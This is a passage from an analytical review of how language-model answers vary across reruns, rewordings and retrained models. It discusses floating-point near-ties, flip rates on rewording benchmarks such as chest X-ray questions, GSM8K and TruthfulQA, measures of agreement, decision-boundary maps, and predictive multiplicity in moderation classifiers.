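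Greedy decoding is sensitive over a narrower range, because its output changes only when the top two tokens switch order. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. The gap between the two logits was about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. BF16 can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so if the logits were in that range, the runs may have differed by a single rounding step. One such step would not reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%, because their logits differ by about 1.4, or roughly eleven steps.

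Fu and colleagues conclude that models probably differ in stability because some produce longer answers or more close calls, rather than because their numerical errors differ. They suggest that counting the close calls in a single run might be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is. This would take much less computation than repeating the run, but they have not tested how well the count predicts actual flips.

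Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. Fu and colleagues used one GPU throughout and changed the other questions in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs at each batch size. Neither result is a good basis for choosing a batch size under other conditions.

### From one token to a different answer

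Even if near-ties are rare, the chance that two runs diverge grows with the length of the text. Suppose that a 1,000-token answer contains 10 near-ties and that each has an independent 5% chance of flipping between two runs. The probability that the two texts diverge is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a 10,000-token chain of thought with 100 near-ties, it rises to 99.4%. This is probably why reasoning models seldom produce exactly the same text twice, even though almost all of their tokens are stable.

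A rounding error that changes one token can change the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. If rounding puts "butter" ahead, the model continues from "butter", and later tokens can differ without any further rounding error.

How much a flipped token matters depends on what the token does. In the Feynman answers, both versions of the birthplace were true. In MadGraph, a program that simulates particle collisions, the antiparticle of the top quark must be written as "t~", and a request that uses "tbar" fails. In a chain of thought, a flip might change the wording of a step or the solution method. If 40% of pairs of runs diverge and a tenth of those reach different conclusions, the final answer differs in 4% of pairs.

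### Stable averages and unstable items

Many studies report stability as the change in an average score, which can hide changes in individual answers. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tests whether models can write commands and other structured outputs for particle-physics software. Code scores each response from 0 to 1 and passes it only if every critical detail is right. Singh and Vempati ran ten models on their own workstation and repeated the 28 main tasks five times with each.

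The mean score varied little, with an average standard deviation of 0.0126. But 49 of the 280 model-task combinations (17.5%) passed in some runs and failed in others. The models ran with their default settings rather than at a stated temperature of zero, so ordinary sampling may have caused many of these changes.

Both results can hold partly because changes in opposite directions cancel. The 49 unstable combinations average 4.9 tasks per model. If each task passed or failed independently with equal probability, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of √(4.9 × 0.25), or about 1.1 tasks. The observed standard deviation averaged 0.94. Nearly five of a model's 28 tasks can therefore be unstable while its total typically moves by only about one.

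Partial credit makes the mean score even more stable, because a response that gets one critical detail wrong fails but can keep most of its points. In the benchmark's main results, the highest score for a failed response was 0.96.

Outputs can also vary without changing the number of passes. Singh and Vempati ran one coding model 100 times on a single request, and it failed every time. By the broader of their two counts, 58 of the responses had wrong or missing physics, and the other 42 failed only on syntax or formatting. Someone trying to fix the failures would see different problems depending on the run.

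*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports only aggregate results. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 the same 993 questions about Scrum, a method for organising the work of software teams whose rules are strict enough to support certification exams. They used three kinds of prompt and ran each combination of model and prompt five times at default settings. Accuracy in the best and worst of the five runs differed by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models never changed.

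A range of 1.6 points is a net change of about 16 questions, but the number of questions whose answers changed may be much higher. The largest standard deviation, 0.583 points, equals 5.8 questions. Under the same coin-toss assumption, about 130 unstable questions would produce it, and about four would produce the smallest, 0.1 points. The true numbers are unknown because five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation and the results don't include a count of changed answers.

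Vilar and colleagues can reasonably conclude that their comparison of models doesn't depend on a lucky run. But an average over 993 questions gives little reassurance to someone who relies on one answer to one question.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of stability for individual questions is the share of questions on which all runs agree. In HEPToolBench, the pass-or-fail results agreed across all runs on 82.5% of questions.

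The agreement rate is the chance that two runs picked at random gave the same answer. If a question was run k times and answer c appeared n_c times, then

agreement rate = Σ n_c × (n_c − 1) / (k × (k − 1))

where the sum covers the different answers. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread after someone has grouped together those with the same meaning. If p_c is the share of runs in group c, then

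semantic entropy = −Σ p_c × log₂ p_c

It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it equals one bit when the answers split evenly between two meanings. For a yes-or-no question with five runs, the measures give:

| Answers | All identical? | Agreement rate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes | Yes | 100% | 0 bits |
| 4 yes, 1 no | No | 60% | 0.72 bits |
| 3 yes, 2 no | No | 40% | 0.97 bits |

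The same data can look more or less stable depending on the measure. Each of the 49 unstable combinations in HEPToolBench must have split either four to one or three to two. The average agreement rate over all 280 combinations was therefore between 89.5% and 93%, while the share of combinations that were stable was 82.5%.

The share of identical answers also falls as the number of runs goes up, because each extra run is another chance to disagree. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, five runs all agree 77% of the time, ten runs 60% and fifty runs 8%. The expected agreement rate is 90.5% however many runs there are. Shares of identical answers from a study with five runs and a study with ten are therefore not directly comparable. The agreement rate is better for such comparisons, and it can also serve as a noise floor in experiments on rewording.

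Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. The 80 Feynman texts have an entropy of at least 3.7 bits if every different text counts as a separate answer. If only the birthplace matters, the entropy is 0.07 bits when "Queens" and "New York City" count as different answers, and zero when they count as the same place. Someone has to choose the grouping that suits the purpose, and using a program to group the answers still involves that choice.

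### The dispute over forcing determinism

Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at temperature zero as a bug to be fixed. If the same input always gives the same output, a developer can reproduce a failure and check whether a change has fixed it. A researcher can also tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from a different batch size. In 2024 work cited by Joshi and colleagues, accuracy on some tasks changed by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero.

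The company also gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for answers it has just produced. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model usually compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave exactly the same numbers, and also when a standard statistical correction was applied for the mismatch.

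Joshi and colleagues argue the opposite. A language model defines a probability for every possible answer, they say, so a system that always returns the same answer hides the rest. Rare harmful answers are especially easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous reply in 1% of samples, a single sample will miss it 99% of the time, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one.

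This is a good argument against testing a model with one greedy run, but a weak one against batch-invariant kernels, which fix the arithmetic and still let the decoder sample. With them, a tester can run a prompt with 100 different seeds, see the spread of answers, and reproduce any answer from its seed. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical variation, and suggest that developers aim for a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning instead of identical text.

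Numerical variation is a poor guide to how a model spreads probability across answers. Since rounding reverses only near-ties, the model must have assigned "Queens" and "New York City" about equal probability. Sampling at a temperature of one would presumably have produced them in similar numbers. Rounding produced them in a ratio of 992 to 8, which would be a badly misleading measure of the model's confidence.

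The concern is more serious for people who see only the finished service. If a provider combines greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels, a reviewer who repeats a question gets the same text whether the margin was large or tiny. On an ordinary server, the reviewer would occasionally see the answer change, which is a sign that the model was close to a boundary. A provider could give a much better warning by returning several sampled answers, or the probabilities of the main alternatives, along with the repeatable answer.

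## Experiments that reword the question without changing its meaning

Rewording experiments change the wording of a question but try to keep its meaning, whereas running one prompt many times measures how much an answer varies when the input stays fixed. Researchers write several rewordings of each question and discard any that mean something else. They then run a model on the rest, usually with greedy decoding, and count how often the answer flips. Mistakes can enter at every step, and the reported flip rate depends heavily on how the researchers handled them.

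### Checking that the meaning stays the same

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) treats two texts as paraphrases if they have the same meaning, even if their words and structure differ. By that standard, "My dog is sick" can replace "My chihuahua is sick" when the listener knows which dog the speaker means. But replacing "chihuahuas" with "dogs" in a sentence about disliking chihuahuas changes the meaning, since the speaker may love every other breed.

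Rewording a medical question can also reverse its correct answer. A model that answers yes to "Is there X?" and no to "Can X be ruled out?" is consistent, so Sadanandan and Behzadan discarded such pairs when they built their chest X-ray benchmark. They had GPT-4 write five or six rewordings of each question, then kept only those that GPT-5-mini judged would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini on 458 of 500 pairs, but both models could make the same mistakes, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that a formal human check would be stronger.

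*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) did compare its automatic checks with human judgment. It tested 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the rewordings and judged whether they were equivalent, and a separate program checked that each version implied the other. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, human annotators agreed with the checks on 92.4% of pairs. Each problem had about eight rewordings, so if the other 7.6% of pairs all changed the meaning and were scattered at random, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty rewording.

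When GPT-5 also had to approve each rewording, human agreement rose to about 97.7%. The stricter check had the largest effect on strong models. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate, the share of problems where the original wording got a different mark from the majority of wordings, fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, while Llama-3 8B's only fell from 13.7% to 13.1%. The general pattern held, as Faghih and colleagues stress, but the stricter check removed between a third and a half of the two GPT-4.1 models' apparent instability.

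### Choosing what to count

Studies should state whether a flip rate is per rewording or per question. If each rewording has an independent 10% chance of flipping the answer, about 27% of questions with three rewordings will have at least one flip, as will 41% of questions with five. The rate per question is therefore usually higher than the rate per rewording, and it grows as researchers add rewordings.

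The choice of an "original" wording is also arbitrary. Suppose a model answers yes to four wordings of a question and no to a fifth. The answer flips on one of the four rewordings if the original is a wording that got a yes, but on all four if the original is the one that got a no. Comparing every pair of wordings avoids this problem, since four of the ten pairs get different answers whichever wording is the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this pairwise count on 500 questions. It correlated at 0.94 with their usual count and ranked the models in the same order, so the choice of original seems to matter little for comparing models.

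Discarding unclear replies, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did, also hides some changes. A model that moves from "yes" to "possibly", or to a contradiction such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", doesn't count as flipping, although a clinician would notice the change.

### Flip rates on chest X-rays

The finished benchmark has 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. It includes 92,856 rewordings that passed the check, or about 3.5 per question. Sadanandan and Behzadan define the flip rate per question, so that a question counts if any of its rewordings changes the answer. Their main results, which include the range of 3% to 37% in the abstract, are labelled as rates per rewording:

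| Model | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma 4B, five layers retrained | 4.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma 4B, all layers retrained | 3.3% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | not given |

The version of MedGemma 4B with all layers retrained had the lowest rate, but it answered only 40.0% of the Valencia questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for the version with five retrained layers. Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that the full retraining made the model memorise patterns in the text.

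Two general-purpose models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, flipped on 19.3% and 22.8% of rewordings from Boston. These figures don't belong in the table because Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the two models only on the 500 hardest questions, meaning those on which the most models had flipped.

Flip rates varied widely with the kind of rewording. They were 6–8% when a synonym replaced a word and 10–15% when the sentence structure changed. They reached 25–35% when the rewording changed how the question framed presence or absence, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" These last rewordings are also the least certain to preserve the question's meaning, since a faint shadow might count as a sign of a disease without being enough to conclude that the disease is present.

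The order of these groups is more believable than the percentages. The ranges can't hold for every model, because one model's overall rate on the Boston questions was only 3.3%. The judge also rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation, yet the list of accepted rewordings includes 16,714 negated ones. If those were the 6.7% it accepted, GPT-4 would have written about 250,000 negated rewordings, but it wrote at most about 160,000 rewordings of all kinds. Some of the figures probably come from before the judge's check.

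Sadanandan and Behzadan traced part of MedGemma 4B's flipping to a feature inside the model that responds to formal phrasing. They also tried rewriting each question into the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which needs no access to the model. In their test of remedies, this lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%. Many wordings of the same question must still have differed after the rewrite, perhaps in the name of the finding, because greedy decoding would have produced almost no flips on identical text.

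### Stability without the image

In the blank-image test described earlier, MedGemma 27B changed its answers less often than MedGemma 4B when questions were reworded, but it also kept more of its answers without the X-ray. In a second test, Sadanandan and Behzadan swapped each X-ray for one from another patient chosen at random. The swap changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's. They conclude that some of the larger model's consistency comes from the text of the question rather than the image.

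Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how common each finding is. If 10% of patients have a finding, two random patients differ on it 18% of the time, so a model that classified every X-ray correctly would change only 18% of its answers after a swap. If the same model answered no for every blank image, it would keep 90% of its answers. High agreement between answers to real and blank images therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the real ones.

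The comparison between the two models is also shaky. On the checked rewordings from the same hospital, the smaller model had the lower flip rate, 6.7% against 10.6%. The blank-image test covered 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, but the checked set has only 956 such questions from Boston, so the test probably used questions from before the check.

Whatever the model, a low flip rate can't show that it uses the image, because a model that answered no to every question would have a flip rate of zero.

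### Right under some wordings, right under all

Average accuracy usually changes little when researchers reword a whole set of questions. In the July study, Faghih and colleagues found that average accuracy across wordings was typically within five points of accuracy on the original wording and never more than 7.3 points away.

The averages hide changes in both directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B got 65 of 385 questions right in their original wording and 65 right by majority vote across wordings. Going by the paper's percentages, 22 questions changed from right to not right, and 22 changed from not right to right. About 45 more switched between a wrong answer and no attempt.

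Models score considerably lower when a question counts as correct only if they answer every wording of it correctly. GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.0% to 70.0% on GSM8K and from 76.3% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, followed this up in October with six benchmarks and about 20 models on each. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini now judged the rewordings that GPT-4.1-mini wrote. The researchers define a question's accessibility as the probability that a model succeeds on a wording of it, and they estimate it from the share of tested wordings that the model gets right. The table gives the median across models for each benchmark:

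| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Depends on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
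| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

On GSM8K, the gap between accuracy and the share of problems answered correctly in every wording was narrower in October than in July. Averaged over the same six Qwen3 models without reasoning, the two figures were 86.4% and 54.5% in July, and 89.6% and 70.5% in October. The stricter check probably explains part of the difference, but the October study also used a different selection of problems and fewer wordings of each.

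In July, Faghih and colleagues interpreted a correct answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it reliably. This is reasonable for open questions, where a guess is unlikely to be right, but it works badly for MMLU, which offers four options. A model that guessed at random on each of seven wordings would be right at least once on 87% of questions, the same as the median in the table. The models were clearly not guessing at random, since a guesser would almost never get all seven right.

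### Two models with the same average

Accessibility also separates models that look alike on average. If a model answers a share A of a question's wordings correctly and a user tries k of them independently, then

chance that all k succeed = Aᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Suppose that one model always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong, while another gets each question right in half of its possible wordings. Both average 50%. If each question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, the first model succeeds every time on 50% of questions and at least once on the same 50%. The second succeeds every time on only about 3% of questions, but at least once on about 97%. The second is better for a user who can recognise a correct answer and try again, but much worse for one who can't.

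Real models show a milder form of the same contrast. In the October study, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 53% of these pairs, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU, but Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on succeeding with all five wordings and 9.3 points behind on succeeding with at least one.

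### How much of the effect is noise

Identical runs sometimes disagree even with greedy decoding, so to show an effect, rewording has to change outcomes more often than repetition does. Faghih and colleagues measured the rate of disagreement by running four model set-ups twice, with identical settings, on 6,596 wordings of 902 GSM8K problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed.

In the July study, two randomly drawn wordings of a GSM8K question got different marks 11% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 8% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with rerun rates of 2.2% and 1.2%. The rewording rates are at least five times as high, but the comparison is rough because the July rewordings went through a looser check.

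The noise matters more for strict counts. Only 2.2% of Qwen3-8B's outcomes changed on the second run, but the changes were spread across enough problems to give 11.6% of them a different accessibility score. Some of the problems that seem sensitive to wording may therefore just vary from run to run.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compared the effect of rewording with that of deliberate random sampling. Four models answered seven wordings of each question, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same one. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, which left little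 room for correctness to vary.

Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one, lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. This is the best evidence that wording itself has an effect, because the comparison holds the model, the questions and the sampling constant. It also suggests that repeating one prompt gives a misleading picture of how reliable a model is for people who phrase things differently.

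### Formatting and newer models

Some earlier work changed the layout of the prompt instead of its wording. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 points, according to Faghih and colleagues. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 7.3 points that rewording produced in July, because it is an extreme swing between formats, while the 7.3 points is the difference between the original wording and an average over many wordings.

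Newer models' answers generally change less when a question is reworded. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate was 12.7% for GPT-3.5 and 3.1% for GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, the improvement was smaller, from 21.8% to 13.9%.

Reasoning has mixed effects. When Faghih and colleagues switched it on in six Qwen3 models in the October study, the average share of GSM8K problems the models got right in every wording rose from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, that share fell by 10.9 points, although accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3.0 points. These comparisons all concern wording, so they don't establish whether current models still have the weakness that Sclar and colleagues found with formatting.

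### A study that found no reliable shift

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no reliable effect of rewording in four recent models. Their prompts ask which of two things to deal with first, for example a healthy dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when rain is falling on both. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these prompts, and two independent model judges approved 262 of the rewordings. Li and colleagues ran each version four times and compared how often each model put the person or animal first, and on how many prompts it did so at least once. The confidence interval for the change included zero on both measures for all four models.

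For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval for the change in how often it put the person or animal first ran from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a large shift in the average. For Jev 1.13, the interval ran from a fall of 22.3 points to a rise of 9.8, so a substantial effect remains possible. The rewordings were also mild, because they had to keep every number, physical detail and option, as well as the order of the options. Li and colleagues note that the result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording.

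The study compared averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change, so it doesn't show how often rewording changed an answer. GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first at least once on 105 of the 262 prompts before rewording and on 105 afterwards, but the two sets of 105 may differ. Even a count of changed prompts would be hard to interpret, because GLM gave both answers across four identical runs on about 38% of the original 285 prompts. The result is consistent with the small changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found in July.

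### Whether the scoring creates the flips

A scorer can record a flip when the model's answer hasn't changed. Suppose a scorer accepts only a single letter, and a model replies "B" to one wording and "the second option" to another. The model has chosen the same option twice, but if B is correct, the scorer marks the first reply right and the second wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025), Hua and colleagues argue that part of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A length limit can have a similar effect. In one of their smaller reruns, Faghih and colleagues cut GSM8K replies off at 256 tokens and warn that this may have inflated the disagreement between runs.

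The objection applies less to the July study. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For open questions, four models graded each reply, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. This avoids rigid matching, but the agreement rule probably also removes borderline replies. GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA cover 405 of the 511 questions, and the results for one Qwen3 model with reasoning cover only 226.

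The choice of categories can matter as much as the grading. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B's replies fell into more than one category on 47.2% of questions, although it answered only 1.1% correctly in their original wording. Nearly all of these changes must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt. Counting only correct answers would make the model look stable, even though a user would sometimes get a false answer and sometimes be told that the model doesn't know.

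## Maps of the decision boundary, and comparisons of retrained models

Rewording experiments test a few wordings of each question. A map of the decision boundary covers a whole region of inputs, so it can show how often neighbouring inputs get different answers.

### A grid of 2,500 queries

In the grid experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues prompted each model with labelled pairs of numbers, such as "64 24" labelled "Bar" and "96 49" labelled "Foo". One map took 2,500 queries, one for each point of the grid.

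In the easiest task, a straight line separates the two labels, and standard classifiers find a smooth boundary with few examples. Given 128 examples each, six language models, including GPT-4o, all produced fragmented maps, in which a small change to the input numbers could change the label.

A model can have a fragmented map and still be highly accurate. A 50 by 50 grid has 4,900 pairs of neighbouring points, and a straight vertical boundary separates 50 of them, or 1%. If a model reproduces this boundary but mislabels 100 isolated points away from it, its accuracy on the grid is 96%, but 450 pairs of neighbours get different labels instead of 50.

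Zhao and colleagues then varied the set-up:

| What they changed | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | No clear link with smoothness, though larger models tended to be more accurate |
| Number of examples, from 8 to 256 | Accuracy tended to rise, but the map stayed fragmented |
| Order of the same 32 examples | The boundary differed between the five orders |
| Names of the labels, such as swapping "Foo" and "Bar" | Predictions flipped |
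| Precision, 4 bits instead of 8 | Labels changed where the model was least certain |

Neither the order of the examples nor names like "Foo" and "Bar" give any information about the task, so these two effects are output instability across a whole map. The boundary therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and reordering the examples changes it.

Training Llama-3-8B on the 128 examples did not smooth the map, but training it on 1,000 other classification tasks did, if the training changed the attention layers or the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Changing only the final layer, which produces the logits, had much less effect. This suggests that much of the irregularity comes from how the model processes and compares the numbers, before it selects a label. A model trained only on tasks with straight-line boundaries also produced smoother maps for curved boundaries and for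 tasks with three or four labels.

Zhao and colleagues also smoothed the map without training, by adding labels for the points where the model was least certain. Those labels came from a simple classifier that already matched the true boundary, and no such classifier is available for most real questions.

These maps are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The numbers 39 and 40 are neighbours on the map, but their digits differ, so they may be further apart for a model that reads them as text. Zhao and colleagues included six text tasks, such as detecting hate speech, but they reduced each text to two coordinates and gave the model those instead of the words. They also judged smoothness by eye, ran the open models at reduced precision, and used models from 2024 or earlier.

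### A boundary for whole texts

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, object that experiments like this one reduce the problem to toy cases, and they propose a boundary that applies to any generated text. Their review of earlier work lists no repeat of the grid experiment on newer models, so it is unclear whether current models would produce smoother maps. They also cite a finding by Mayne and colleagues that models give unreliable accounts of which changes to an input would change their answer, so asking a model where its boundary lies is a poor substitute for measuring it.

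Their definition treats every possible text as a separate answer. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A prompt lies on the boundary if two different texts tie for the highest probability. To measure how close a prompt is to such a tie, Liang and colleagues define its decision potential:

potential = (log P(most probable text) − log P(second most probable text))²

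For a one-token answer, the potential is the square of the margin. It is 0.16 if the top two texts have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and about 0.001 if they have probabilities of 30% and 29%. Plotting the potential as a height above each prompt gives a surface, and the decision boundary is the contour at height zero.

Calculating the potential exactly would require finding the top two among all possible texts. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and can handle 32,768 tokens of text, which by Liang and colleagues' count allows about 10¹⁶⁹'⁷⁹⁰ texts. Their approximation uses a sample instead:

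1. Sample K texts from the model for one prompt, where K is typically a few thousand.
2. Calculate the log probability of each text from the model's logits.
3. Take the two most probable distinct texts in the sample and square the difference between their log probabilities.
4. Repeat this for every prompt of interest.

To draw a map, researchers take the model's last hidden state for each prompt, compress it to two coordinates, and fill in the colours between the prompts by interpolation. The compression method therefore determines where each prompt appears on the map, but not its colour.

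### How good the approximation is

The result is exact if the sample contains the two most probable texts. If the sample contains the top text and some other text whose log probability is within η of the runner-up's, Liang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

η × (2Δ + η)

where Δ is the true gap between the top two log probabilities. The chance that the sample fails to meet this condition is at most (1 − p₁)ᴷ + (1 − p₂)ᴷ. Here p₁ is the probability of the top text, and p₂ is the combined probability of all the texts that could stand in for the runner-up, including the runner-up itself.

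This guarantee is useful for short answers. If the top two texts have probabilities of 5% and 4%, then 93 samples give at least a 95% chance of an exact result. In a test with long outputs, averaging 7,505 tokens, the top text from Llama-3.1-8B had a mean probability of only 5.86 × 10⁻¹³. It would take about five trillion samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a text that rare even once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend analysing long outputs one token at a time.

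They also state a more general bound, which shrinks as K grows:

error ≤ 2R² × √(ln(4/δ) / 2K)

R is the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities in the sample. The bound should hold with a probability of about 1 − δ whenever the sample is nearly certain to include the top text, but it can fail. Suppose that a model gives one text a probability of 90%, a second text 0.01%, and 1,998 other texts 0.005% each. A sample of 1,000 texts misses the second text 90% of the time. When it does, the estimated potential is 96.0 and the true one is 82.9. The error is 13.1, but the bound for δ = 0.05 allows only 9.0. The proof wrongly treats the second most likely text as no harder to find than the top text. It also applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the largest values in a sample.

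Liang and colleagues compared smaller samples with a reference sample of 20,000 texts. With 10,000 texts, the error was below 64 in 90% of cases and below 256 in 99%. An error of 64 is large enough to confuse an exact tie with a prompt whose top text is about 3,000 times as probable as the next. On the inputs they examined, relative errors were close to zero by 2,500 texts, so the largest errors probably occur where the potential is high, which would matter less for finding the boundary. The reference sample can also miss a rare runner-up, so agreement with it shows that the estimate is stable but not necessarily correct.

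### What this boundary separates

A tie between two whole texts differs from a tie in greedy decoding. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, at 50% each, and after B, one continuation has a probability of 80%. The most probable whole text starts with B, at 32% against 30% for each text that starts with A, but greedy decoding picks A. A prompt can therefore lie on Liang and colleagues' boundary even when the greedy output is not close to changing.

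The same example contradicts their claim that temperature leaves the boundary unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the best text starting with A has a probability of 35% and the best starting with B has 29%, so the order reverses. Their proof doesn't account for softmax rescaling the probabilities differently after different first tokens.

The two texts may also give the same answer in different words. Liang and colleagues found that the top two texts differed by an average of 15% where the potential was below 0.1, compared with 32% where it was below 10. They conclude that the texts are not trivial variants. But when discussing these figures, they describe a low potential as high confidence, which reverses their own definition. By that definition, the texts closest to a tie were the most alike. A 15% difference can still change a yes to a no, but many of these ties may only concern phrasing.

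In their main application, they mapped models before and after safety training, using harmful requests as prompts, and found a flatter surface with lower potentials after the training. They interpret the low areas as regions that strongly favour refusal. But a low potential means only that the top two texts are nearly tied, perhaps because both are refusals with different wording. Telling whether a request is close to getting a harmful answer would require sorting the texts by meaning and comparing the total probability of refusals with that of harmful replies.

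### Equally accurate models that disagree

A map describes one set of weights. Retraining a model on the same data usually produces different weights, because training starts from random values and goes through the data in a random order, both of which are controlled by a random seed.

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of image classifiers. Networks with different designs had visibly different boundaries, while retraining the same design gave very similar ones, especially when the layers were wide. Very narrow networks also reproduced their boundaries well, so reproducibility did not simply rise with size. But two networks with similar boundaries can still disagree on many cases if many cases lie close to those boundaries.

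Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. Their accuracy limits how often two such models can disagree. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they give different answers. If each is 90% accurate, each is wrong on 10% of cases, so they can disagree on at most 20%, which happens when they are never wrong on the same case.

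In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed two measures that compare a baseline model with every competing model whose error rate is at most ε higher.

- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single competing model disagrees with the baseline.
- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline.

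They prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, which gives the 20% above when ε is zero. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different competitors can disagree on different cases. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Each of four models gets one group wrong:

| Group | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
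| 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

All four models are 75% accurate, and no model of this type does better. Any two disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. On every case, at least one model disagrees with the others, so ambiguity is 100%. If a developer deployed model A, each of the 100 people could point to an equally accurate model that would have decided their case differently.

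Marx and colleagues also measured both quantities on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. A model 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17% of people, and the predictions for 44% depended on the choice of model. These are worst cases, because the researchers used an exact search to find the competing models that disagreed most. Ordinary retraining would probably produce models that disagree less.

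*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports similar figures from a sample of 100 models instead of an exhaustive search. Models of similar quality could give conflicting predictions for 38% of cases on COMPAS and 50% on a dataset about high-school students. The paper attributes this to the models often giving different classes nearly equal scores. Many cases therefore had small margins, so a slight shift in the boundary could change their predicted class.

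### Moderation models that differ only in their seed

The best evidence from language models concerns content moderation. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) used RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. They took a version already adapted to toxic text and trained 40 copies on the same set of toxic and harmless statements, changing only the random seed. They discarded five copies that were less accurate than a public reference model by more than a set tolerance, then ran the other 35 on several collections of statements. They repeated the experiment with a second RoBERTa model and kept 16 of 20 copies.

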